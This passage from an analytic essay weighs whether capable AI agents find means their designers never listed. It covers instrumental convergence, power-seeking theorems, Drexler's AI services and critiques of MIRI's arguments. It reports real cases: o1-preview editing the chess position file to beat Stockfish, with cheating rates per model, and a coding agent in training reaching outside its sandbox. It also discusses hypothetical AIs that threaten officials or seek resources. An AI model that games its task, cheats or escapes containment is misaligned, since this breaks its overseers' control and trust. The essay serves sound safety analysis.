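An observer can sometimes recognise an agent's subgoals without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine containing superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently from one place to another, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, turned this idea into a forecast. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, both expect an agent to want to survive, keep its current desires, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever its final goal. Bostrom also lists better technology. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi can't do so if someone has switched it off, won't do so if it stops wanting to, and can calculate more of them with more hardware.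 Bostrom combines this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. Together they imply that we could foresee many of an agent's subgoals without knowing anything about its final goal. Bostrom concluded that even the agent that wants digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats, which might include people.

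Several defenders of the open-ended view accept this forecast. Arbital's page on Deep Blue and RandomBlue rejects the idea that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves. Yampolskiy ends his paper on unpredictability by saying that final goals can be arbitrary but that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. He suggests that these goals reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible, though he doesn't give the argument there. The two views conflict much less than their names suggest, because the open-ended view is about exact steps and this one is about results and broad categories of steps.

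Bostrom starts from the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and infers that many agents will probably pursue them. The philosophers Gallow and Thorstad both think that conclusion needs an argument of its own. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much of his time and might fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to stockpile resources. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

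The degree of power-seeking also matters, because it is much safer to predict that an agent will want some power than that it will take as much as it can. Thorstad very much hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank and has no wish to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors.

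### Power in a small graph

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the thesis for Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. When γ is close to 1, the agent cares almost as much about the distant future as about the next step.

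Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they ask how well an agent could do from a given state *s*, on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the definition subtracts because the agent cannot control it. E is the average over reward functions, and the factor in front turns a total over an endless future into an average per step.

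The example is a graph small enough to work through by hand. The agent starts at a point with three exits. One leads to an "off" state, where it stays forever. The other two lead to a left room and a right room, and it can't leave either room once it enters. Each room has two inner states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in one state but must leave the other immediately. Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

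- In the off state, the agent gets the same reward forever. The average is 1/2, so the power of this state is 1/2.
- In either inner state of the right room, the agent can go to whichever of the two has the higher reward and stay there. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the power is 2/3.
- In the left-room state where it can stay, the power is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. This is lower because, if the other state has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every second step.

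More options mean more power in this example, but that doesn't show what the agent will do. To address that, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. They say that an action tends to be optimal if, for any original function, it is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the alternative is. The right room contains a copy of the left room, plus an extra option. So for each version that makes going left optimal, swapping the rewards of the two rooms gives a version that makes going right optimal. Going right is therefore optimal for at least as many versions as going left.

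The result about shutdown concerns an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. It can stay forever in any of four states: the off state, one state on the left and two on the right. If the four rewards differ, the off state has the highest in exactly a quarter of the shuffles. Moving back and forth in the left room is one more alternative to shutdown, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least three-quarters of cases. Turner and Tadepalli prove this bound for this graph in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). With a thousand states to stay in, including the off state, the same count would give at least 99.9%. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

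The theorem applies to optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. Turner devotes a chapter of his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), to extending the theory to learned policies. The original paper's best-known claim, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, is a conjecture.

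The most questionable assumption is that every shuffle counts equally. Thorstad tests it by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. If we accept this, developers could make agents safe simply by telling them about Dreamland. Alternatively, a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. This second answer is more plausible, but it undermines the original argument, because counting states is then a poor guide to whether an agent will avoid shutdown.

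Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit one. The theorem is still mathematically correct, but it is a good basis for forecasts only when the observer knows almost nothing about where the agent's values came from. Developers know more than that about a system they trained, although the agent that collected keys shows that they can still be wrong.

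### An agent with random desires

Gallow also starts from ignorance about the agent's goals, but he reaches a different list of subgoals. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desire for each possible world is an independent random draw. The description of a world includes what Sia does in it, so she can care about means as well as results. In any one-off choice between two acts, she is therefore equally likely to prefer either one.

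Gallow finds three biases in more complicated choices. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. This bias can be slight. In his example with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

The second bias is towards keeping her current desires. Suppose that Sia can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will certainly make her choose *a*. If she keeps them, she gets the better of two worlds, and if she changes them, she gets a third. When the values she places on the three worlds are drawn from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that the best world is one she can reach by keeping her desires. Southan, Ward and Semler are sceptical of convergence even here. They argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

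The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With ten prizes, the first has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so there is a 90% chance that she waits on the first day.

The bias towards having more choices later resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards power or survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. The bias makes her more likely to play, and so to risk death. Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or self-improvement. He also stresses that a bias can make one act more likely than another without making it likely.

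One reader of a draft objected that Sia's desires shouldn't be independent, because real agents would value similar worlds similarly. Gallow replied that if this was the wrong way to represent the orthogonality thesis, he would like to hear the right one. The reply seems fair as a response to Bostrom, but it also means that we can learn little from Gallow's results, or from those of Turner and colleagues, about agents whose goals come from training.

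*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original thesis. It compares positions by everything an agent could bring about from each, including all the probabilities it could give to each final outcome. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Survival fits this description fairly well, because an agent that stays alive can usually bring about whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing. Free information fits too, since the agent can always ignore it. Money and computing power fit less well, because they don't help with every goal.

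Gallow and Tarsney can both be right, because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney's comparison works only if the agent can reach the same outcomes from both positions. If the description of an outcome includes how the agent got there, as it does for Sia, then no position offers everything that another does. So the forecast depends heavily on whether the agent cares only about results. In the tournament room, White wants a recorded win and doesn't care how it gets one, so Tarsney's argument applies to it quite well. The argument would apply less well if White also preferred not to deceive anyone.

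Tarsney accepts that almost every real choice gives up some possibilities to gain others, and his two strongest results don't apply to such choices. He also proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. He expects forecasts based on convergence to be most useful for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

Even when convergence holds, it can be used to predict only a category of subgoal. The tournament's organisers could use it to predict that White would benefit from controlling the cameras, which might be reason enough to protect the passwords. They couldn't use it to predict that White would write to the technician in his employer's name. None of these theorems can establish how often systems pursue such subgoals in tests, which is an empirical question.

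### Ruling outcomes out

People can also predict by ruling outcomes out. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought it "ridiculous" to claim that we can't make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI. Nielsen suggested starting with whatever the laws of physics exclude. This also rules out any plan that depends on a physically impossible outcome.

The chemical limit on turning lead into gold is a good example because we know why it holds. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons and leave atomic nuclei alone, but lead and gold differ in their nuclei, which have 82 and 79 protons, so no choice of reagents can turn one into the other. However, the limit rules out only chemical methods. A particle accelerator can knock three protons out of a lead nucleus, and an agent that simply wanted gold could buy some.

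Another example from Arbital, which Yampolskiy also quotes, concerns faster-than-light travel. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe so large and old. If ships could travel faster than light to places nobody had visited before, civilisations from much farther away could have reached us by now, and their absence would be even harder to explain. Arbital rightly calls this weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, because if there are no other civilisations, we can't infer anything from their absence about how fast ships can go. Relativity is a much better reason to doubt that such travel is possible.

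An observer can sometimes predict the large-scale behaviour of a process without being able to predict its details. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied irreducible processes in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Yampolskiy reports that they built coarser automata that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the originals without the small-scale details.

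This probably applies only partly to agents. We can predict the pressure of a gas because the effects of individual molecules mostly average out. An agent, however, picks small actions because they have large effects. A password, for example, is only a few characters long, and a coarse description of the tournament room would leave it out.

How confidently we can rule out an outcome depends on what supports that conclusion. Some limits are theorems, such as Turing's result on the halting problem. We can also prove that an agent that can only guess at a random 128-bit password will need about 1.7 × 10^38 guesses on average. But these proofs apply to a particular model of what the agent can do, and the password proof no longer applies if the agent can ask the technician for the password.

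The laws of physics are supported by a huge number of experiments that could have contradicted them, rather than by mathematical proof. Many limits in computer science have neither proof nor experiments of this kind behind them, and experts believe them mainly because nobody has found a way around them. One of these was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. The hypothesis was that the time any method needs to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers widely assumed this and used it to argue that many other problems are hard too.

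In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). Arguments that relied on the hypothesis have lost that support. A subexponential running time can still grow far too fast for practical use, so the refutation doesn't by itself make large instances practical to solve. But an observer who had predicted that no agent could find a subexponential method for 3-SAT would have been wrong.

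If many experts have failed to find a method, that is decent evidence that people won't find it soon. It is much weaker evidence that an agent that searches better than people won't find it, and the exclusion is supposed to cover such agents. The belief that P differs from NP, which would mean that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, is unproved and rests partly on the same sort of evidence.

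### What a correct forecast leaves out

A forecast that an agent will achieve its goal covers only the part of the world that the goal is about. Kasparov could win with any of a vast number of final positions on the board, and predicting that he will win doesn't identify which one. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport can correctly predict that he will get there without predicting whether the friend will run a red light or scrape a parked car. He may be fairly sure that neither will happen, but only because he knows what his friend is like, not because the friend wants to get him there on time.

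Side effects are the most serious omission. Yampolskiy writes that there are infinitely many paths to every desirable state of the world, and that the great majority are unsafe, mostly because of their side effects. He doesn't say how he weighs the paths, and the objection to Bensinger's random plans applies here too. Even so, knowing which outcome an agent will bring about doesn't rule out its taking a harmful path there.

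Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the biomedical literature, and within weeks it has given every living person several tumours to test millions of compounds. Someone who had predicted a quick cure might well have been right. Thorstad doubts that an advanced system would interpret its instructions so crudely, and points out that current language models show a good understanding of morality. That may be a good reason to expect fewer side effects, but it adds a claim about what else the system cares about to the prediction that it will find a cure.

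Convergence on common subgoals helps predict side effects, and some of the predictions are reassuring. Turner and colleagues consider a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase permanently reduces the robot's options, so their theorem suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking it immediately. But the theorem concerns only the robot's own options, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from other agents. The tendency also holds for most reward functions but not all. A robot rewarded only for crossing quickly would knock over a vase that stood on the fastest route.

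## The view that real systems keep to a narrow set of means

Thorstad's doubt that an advanced system would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer suggests that the systems people build may use only a small, mostly familiar part of what is physically open to them. A librarian could physically commit thousands of crimes, but a list of them would barely help us predict her working day. On this view, a list of everything a machine could physically do is similarly little help, and we should predict its behaviour from how people built and trained it, because that determines which options it considers.

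### Many services with small budgets

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler starts from what AI systems do, which is to perform tasks for people. He expects a growing collection of "comprehensive AI services" that together can do almost anything, including developing a new service when someone needs one. He objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with a goal. Some of the services may be agents, but none has to pursue a goal across the whole world.

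Drexler said in his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that a service does roughly what somebody wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which might know hundreds of languages and catch things that native speakers miss but would still be a translation app. Such a system might need to know a great deal about the world, so its narrowness comes from its task rather than from ignorance.

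In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes how AI systems could carry out large projects. Suppose a city wants a football stadium. Several AI models propose competing plans, other models look for faults in them, and officials choose a plan. Separate systems, each with fixed authority and a fixed budget, then carry out tasks such as ordering steel or designing the drains. Other systems monitor the results, and the planners revise the plan. Drexler points out that human institutions already work like this and have sent spacecraft to the Moon without anyone understanding the whole project.

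The planners in this scheme can still generate subproblems that nobody listed, but at that stage a subproblem is only text, which the officials can discard. The systems that act on the world receive their subproblems from someone else.

Budgets also matter, because a service that has to finish its job cheaply faces the kind of cost that would have stopped Soares's broom. However, a budget restrains only the spending it counts. A system with little money for labour could stay within budget by persuading volunteers to work for free, or by shifting its costs to another department.

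Drexler also uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, it can be combined with a bounded goal, which gives an agent little reason to gather unlimited resources. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) adds that Bostrom's argument applies only to systems that actually pursue final goals, and that many people who repeat the argument forget this condition.

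The planner is the weakest point in the scheme. Combining narrow services to do something new requires a broad understanding of the world, and a service that learns to combine them could itself become an open-ended agent. Drexler relies on competition to prevent this, giving rival planners and critics opposing jobs so that they can't easily collude. But the critics and officials still have to recognise harmful steps, and they may do no better than the 11th-century observers did with the copper tubing.

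People may also want agents. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, lists this among the important questions he says little about. Drexler writes in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably" in a world of AI services. He also says that systems made of many components have become dominant, but his evidence is a Berkeley post from February 2024, and such a system can contain an agent that picks its own steps. The services model is a good argument that broad ability doesn't require an open-ended agent, but a much weaker argument that nobody will build one.

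### Staying on the board

A chess engine can beat every human player and still do nothing to stop people switching it off. Like AlphaGo, it can't represent anything outside its game, and nothing in its training rewards doing so. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network in small steps towards a better score. If the score depends only on chess, any capacity the network used for modelling its surroundings would leave less for analysing the board.

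This shows that a system can optimise extremely hard inside a domain without any tendency to leave it. In an online exchange among people who work on AI risk, one participant argued that scientific research could be like chess in this respect. In this commenter's view, an AI is directly dangerous only if it chooses an output for its effect on the future. Suppose trainers reward a system for scientific insight, judged without regard to how anyone will use it. Its design for a fusion rocket may lead someone to build the rocket, but the system has no reason to aim for that effect, because it played no part in the reward.

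Two researchers who consider capable science systems dangerous by default disagreed. They thought chess engines were safe because legal moves are easy to specify and check, and because modelling anything except the board doesn't help an engine. They thought neither reason applies to research. Research involves measurements and experiments, and the researchers doubted that existing simulations could produce a working fusion rocket without them. People also judge research by whether it is useful and convincing, so a system has to understand people to score well. And whether a rocket design is good depends on its consequences, such as whether the rocket works or its metal parts fail.

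The commenter conceded that a system that did everything in science, including the experiments, would be dangerous, and defended only assistants that work on theory. The researchers conceded that a safe science system was possible in principle, and that one can define success in a formal proof without mentioning the future. They also suggested an intermediate case, in which the AI looks for a design that would work in an imagined world. That world would be similar enough to ours for the rocket to fly, but the AI would have no goals about the real one. The commenter accepted this for engineering but warned against making the imagined world too realistic. For instance, a simulation of building a fusion reactor probably shouldn't include detailed political opponents who might block construction, because a system that practised getting round them would be learning to defeat people.

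They still disagreed about which kind of solution training would find. The commenter thought that a system would ignore the real future whenever the problem allowed it, because ignoring it is simpler. The researchers replied that for something like a cancer cure, the designers can only define success in terms of patients who are alive and well. They added that a useful system would have to reason about consequences to overcome obstacles its designers hadn't thought of.

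The researchers seem right about medicine and much of engineering, and the commenter seems right about mathematics and some theoretical work. But an engineer can work out how a bridge would collapse without wanting it to, so reasoning about consequences does not by itself mean preferring some of them. The chess comparison probably holds best where someone can check an answer without trying it out. If the only real test is to build the thing, keeping the system's attention inside the domain is much harder.

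### Subgoals that answer to a plan

A subgoal usually has limits, because the agent adopted it only to serve another goal. The father who wanted to get his son to nursery school took on the subgoal of buying a battery, but he would have dropped it if a neighbour had offered them a lift. He also wouldn't have spent three days comparing batteries or used his savings to buy the shop, because his son would then have missed school. The General Problem Solver applied a crude limit of this kind by dropping a subgoal that was no easier than the goal it came from.

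The subgoals in a plan often share the same time and money, so one that uses too much makes the others less likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has two parts that both have to succeed, and that a part with *h* hours of work succeeds with probability *h* / (*h* + 1). If the agent splits ten hours evenly, each part has a chance of 5/6, and the whole plan has a chance of about 69%. If one part takes nine of the hours, its chance rises to 90%, but the plan's chance falls to 45%. If it takes all ten, the plan is certain to fail. An agent that plans well will therefore limit what each subgoal uses so that enough is left for the others.

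A mind can keep its subprocesses to a narrow set of means by managing them. If you want coffee for the caffeine but the coffee machine is broken, you might settle for tea. You wouldn't then want the part of your mind in charge of getting coffee to keep pushing for a trip to the coffee shop. One online proposal holds that minds control such subprocesses by limiting the options they can consider, monitoring them and shutting them down when necessary. A mind can do this more or less closely, but blocking a few bad options may mean blocking many more good ones, which makes the subprocess weaker. The proposal predicts that loosely managed AI systems will tend to outcompete closely managed ones for this reason. It favours subprocesses that are honest and cooperative to begin with and so need little control.

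Subgoals can also become permanent. In evolution, some early genes had no special status at first but are now very hard to replace because so many later genes depend on them. Similarly, an agent may adopt a strategy for one purpose and then build so many other habits on it that the strategy outlasts the purpose. The agent that collected keys and ignored the chests had also come to value a means for its own sake.

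A bigger problem for the argument is that a parent goal limits a subgoal only when the subgoal would interfere with it. The father might avoid robbing the shop because the police would delay him. If he could take a battery without anyone noticing, the goal of reaching the school would give him no reason not to. He leaves the battery alone because he also cares about other things. Similarly, the broom's second pail serves the goal of a full cauldron, so that goal gives the broom no reason to avoid it. We therefore have good reason to expect that a competent agent won't let one subgoal ruin its plan, but we can't infer from this how it will treat people outside the plan. And if the main goal has no limit, the subgoal of gathering resources for it may have no limit either.

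### Habits learned from people

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, which is a reason to doubt Bensinger's comparison of machine plans to random draws. A model trained on millions of accounts of people applying for permits, booking trains and settling disputes will tend to suggest the usual ways of doing these things. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir, Simplicia finds it plausible that if developers approximate human language and then train the result to answer like a helpful, honest assistant, they will get a helpful, honest assistant. Doomimir replies that of course this seems to work, because training optimised the assistant to seem good to people.

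How strong Doomimir's reply is depends on what the trainers can see. Suppose they reward a model for getting building permits, and can't tell an honest application from one with a forged letter. If forgery gets more permits, training will favour it, whatever the model learned from human text. Human habits are therefore most likely to survive training in the parts of a plan that people check.

Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of dogs and cattle, in which people selected animals for usefulness. Because a system's own survival is not part of its training objective, he doesn't expect it to develop a basic drive to survive. But he adds that human text depicts many people who fear death, seek power and pursue long-term aims, and that a model can reproduce these patterns when the context brings them out. He thinks these patterns are easier to change than a basic drive would be.

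Copying human habits doesn't guarantee that a system will use harmless means, because people have offered bribes and forged messages, and have written about both at length. The main benefit of copying is that the system's bad ideas are likely to be ones people have already had, which makes them easier to anticipate. This benefit is limited, because some human restraint comes from weaknesses that a system may not share. A dishonest clerk forging letters would get tired or caught long before she reached ten thousand.

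Systems can also go beyond human methods. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo, learned Go without any information about human games. Starting from scratch, it became far better than any human player in three days, according to *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its views on the danger of superhuman AI.

Finding better moves at Go is very different from forging a message to a technician. A system might well go beyond human techniques and still keep human scruples, especially if its trainers keep rewarding those scruples. But it would then keep them because of the later training, and they could fail wherever that training failed.

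### The charge of diagnostic dilution

Another, more general objection to *The Problem* is that it reasons about agents in general when it should reason about the useful systems people would build. A critic calls this mistake "diagnostic dilution". Suppose we want to know how likely an outcome A is, given some fact X. If we instead work out how likely A is given a vaguer fact Y that X implies, we discard the other information in X.

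The critic gives the example of guessing how many children a stranger has. The answer is a non-negative whole number that a computer can store in 32 bits, and more than 99.9% of such numbers are above a million. If we forgot that we were counting children, we might conclude that the stranger probably has more than a million.

In the critic's reconstruction of MIRI's argument, X is that an AI builds football stadiums, Y is that it is a goal-directed agent, and A is that it eliminates people who might threaten its plans. X seems to imply Y, because when we imagine the AI building a stadium, we see that it would have to behave in a goal-directed way. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, A is likely given Y. But if we keep imagining the AI at work, we find that it doesn't have to eliminate anyone to build a stadium. We reach A only if we ignore X after inferring Y from it.

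One defender of MIRI's argument replied with a calculation. Some goal-directed agents are harmless, and these include any harmless stadium builders. Therefore:

1 − P(A | Y) ≥ P(X | Y) × (1 − P(A | X))

If 99% of goal-directed agents are dangerous but only half of stadium builders are, stadium builders can make up at most 2% of goal-directed agents. The charge of dilution therefore matters only if systems that carry out long projects are unusual among goal-directed agents, and the defender thought they were typical.

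The critic replied that they are extremely rare among the agents that the convergence thesis considers, because hardly any of those agents would complete a given list of jobs that people want done. The reply seems right. The calculation is correct, but "most goal-directed agents" includes a vast number that nobody would ever build. Thorstad objects to counting every shuffled reward function equally for much the same reason.

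Other defenders argued that the example leaves out the danger. Developers might try to train an AI to build stadiums legally and end up with one whose goal is to build them, legally or not. That AI might threaten the mayor to get a permit if it expected to get away with doing so. Building a real stadium also involves squatters, dishonest contractors and hostile officials, so the AI needs some way of dealing with opponents. And an AI that had to maximise a stadium's income, with no end date, would have reason to take control of much more than a building site.

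The critic answered that we know only that the system builds stadiums, not whether it wants them or in what way. The critic accepted that an AI under attack would have to defend itself, but said it could resist hackers without resisting its owners.

According to the critic, MIRI's conclusion needs an extra premise, that capable systems with some signs of goal-directedness will also develop the other traits of goal-directed agents. Soares defends something close to this in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. The critic doubts it, because developers could get a stadium builder without those other traits. They could combine many subsystems and use each one in conditions close to those they had tested, or train one system in an accurate simulation and watch how it behaved there. One reader pointed out that a simulated world would be too big to watch in full, so subtle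 harm could still go unnoticed.

The critic's logical point is sound, but the description "builds stadiums" leaves out much of what developers would know about the system, such as how they had trained it, what they had rewarded and how it had behaved in tests. That information could make the danger look larger or smaller than a general argument about agents suggests.

### Where the three views part

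The three views give different answers to four questions, all of which depend partly on evidence about real systems:

1. Do agents find means that nobody listed? The open-ended view expects this of any capable agent that optimises hard in a rich domain. Those who rely on instrumental convergence expect it too, but think that many of the new means will serve familiar subgoals such as survival or gaining resources. The narrow view expects new means mostly inside the task's own domain.
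2. Can people forecast these means? On the open-ended view, they can't forecast the particular means that a smarter agent will choose. Convergence might let them forecast the category. If real systems mostly do what training rewarded, tests in realistic conditions should be a good guide to both.
3. Can developers restrict the choice in advance? Drexler's services depend on fixed tasks, authority and budgets. If people can't imagine all of an agent's strategies, though, any restriction they write may have gaps that they can't foresee.
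4. Can an observer see a harmful subproblem in time to stop it? The officials in Drexler's scheme have to spot it in a written plan. The open-ended view suggests that they might read every step and still not understand what the steps were for.

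## Do searches and agents find means their designers did not list?

Search programs and AI agents have both found means their designers did not list, sometimes surprising the people who built or tested them. This happened in four very different cases: an evolutionary program designing a circuit, language models playing chess, a coding agent in training, and two models attacking a simulated company network. It is harder to say whether anyone could have predicted what these systems did. A means is unforeseen if nobody thought of it beforehand, but it is unforeseeable only if people with the designers' knowledge would have missed it even after a serious effort to list the possibilities. The open-ended view needs unforeseeable means, because more careful designers could have anticipated the rest.

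### An oscillator that worked as a radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an experiment in which Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Such an algorithm starts with random designs, scores them, and makes new designs by combining and altering the best ones.

Layzell wanted a 25 kHz signal. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor and a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. He therefore gave the algorithm ten transistors and no capacitors. Programmable switches could connect the transistors in any combination. For each design, the computer set the switches and measured the real circuit's output.

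In early trials he rewarded only oscillation and got nowhere, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. So he also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. For outputs above 60 Hz, the score was:

score = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency and *k* is a constant. *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest of 20 readings, so their ratio is 1 when the signal is perfectly steady. The last factor is largest when *f* equals the target. At 60 Hz or below, the score was just *a*.

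Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. But when the researchers checked the circuits with an oscilloscope, they found that some that had scored well did not oscillate stably. These circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. The 20 readings covered only two milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

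The designers had in mind networks of ten transistors, but the search could use anything physical that could affect the output, such as the board, the switches and other equipment in the room. In earlier experiments, some of Layzell's circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because the programmer would have had to specify in advance how the surroundings could affect the circuit.

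The algorithm had no model of radio, or of anything else, so finding an unlisted means takes no intelligence. It doesn't require a computer either. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask put electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where metal threads grew between them, and supplied more current when the threads behaved as he wanted. In about half a day he had trained the dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. But neither system took on a subproblem as an agent does. The father knew why he needed a battery, whereas nothing in Layzell's algorithm represented picking up a signal as a step towards a better score.

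The experimenters did not foresee radio reception, but they probably could have. Layzell had set the 60 Hz limit to exclude mains hum, which is 50 Hz in Britain, so he had already thought of one outside signal that could produce a misleading score. An electronics engineer asked to name others might well have mentioned nearby computers. The wide set of options was also deliberate. In a co-written article for artists, Bird explains that the result was possible only because the experimenters had relaxed many of the usual engineering constraints.

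### Language models that edited the chessboard

In early 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, tested whether language models would cheat at chess. According to TIME, they told seven models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any of them. Fortune (2025) reported that the models entered their moves through a shell, a program that carries out typed commands.

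The obvious options were legal moves, but the shell also let a model run other programs and change files. One of those was the text file that stored the position of the pieces, much as the board did in the tournament room.

The researchers gave each model a scratchpad, a text box for working out its next move. In one game it was losing, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote there that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file to give itself a dominant position, and Stockfish resigned. In other games, models used Stockfish itself to choose their moves.

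| Model | Tried to cheat without a hint | Succeeded without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 37% of trials | 6% of trials |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 11% of trials | No |
| o1 and o3-mini (OpenAI) | No | No |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | No | No |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | No, only after hints | No |

Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model, but its executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, called the rates approximate because developers often change their models without telling users. o1-preview had cheated more in preliminary tests, and the researchers left those results out after the rate fell. R1's success rate may be too low, because heavy demand made the model unreliable and the researchers couldn't give it as much time to think.

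The Decoder reported that the researchers had neither expected nor asked o1-preview to change the file. That may be true of the first time it happened, but the study TIME described set out to measure cheating, so by then the researchers knew what to look for. The method was not unusual either, since people have long edited saved files to cheat at computer games.

The set-up may also have encouraged cheating. The researchers suspected that describing the engine as "powerful" was enough to prompt o1-preview to cheat. The models also had almost no chance of winning by legal moves, so their cheating fits Simon's suggestion that search widens when good options are scarce. Once it was losing, o1-preview wrote that it needed a completely different approach. Trials against an engine that the models could beat would test this explanation, and trials with an explicit instruction to make only legal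 moves would show how much depended on the vague wording of the goal.

The study is evidence against the idea that a system given a chess task will try to win only by playing chess, but it also gives the narrow view some support. All seven models had similar tools, yet five never tried to cheat without a hint. One of the five was o1, a more powerful model that OpenAI released months after o1-preview, so greater ability did not by itself lead to more cheating. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, thought OpenAI might have tightened its safeguards. TIME pointed out that it was unclear whether OpenAI had blocked cheating in this kind of test or made its models less deceptive in general. Only the broader change would help predict the models' behaviour in other settings.

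### ROME and the cryptocurrency

The third case happened during training, and nobody was testing for it. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the development of a coding agent called ROME. A typical training task consisted of a description, a software environment and automatic tests. The agent ran commands and edited files, then received a score. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring behaviour more likely.

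The designers expected ROME to work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything else. They had rules limiting each sandbox's network access, but the agent's commands could still reach external computers and use processors that the team needed for training.

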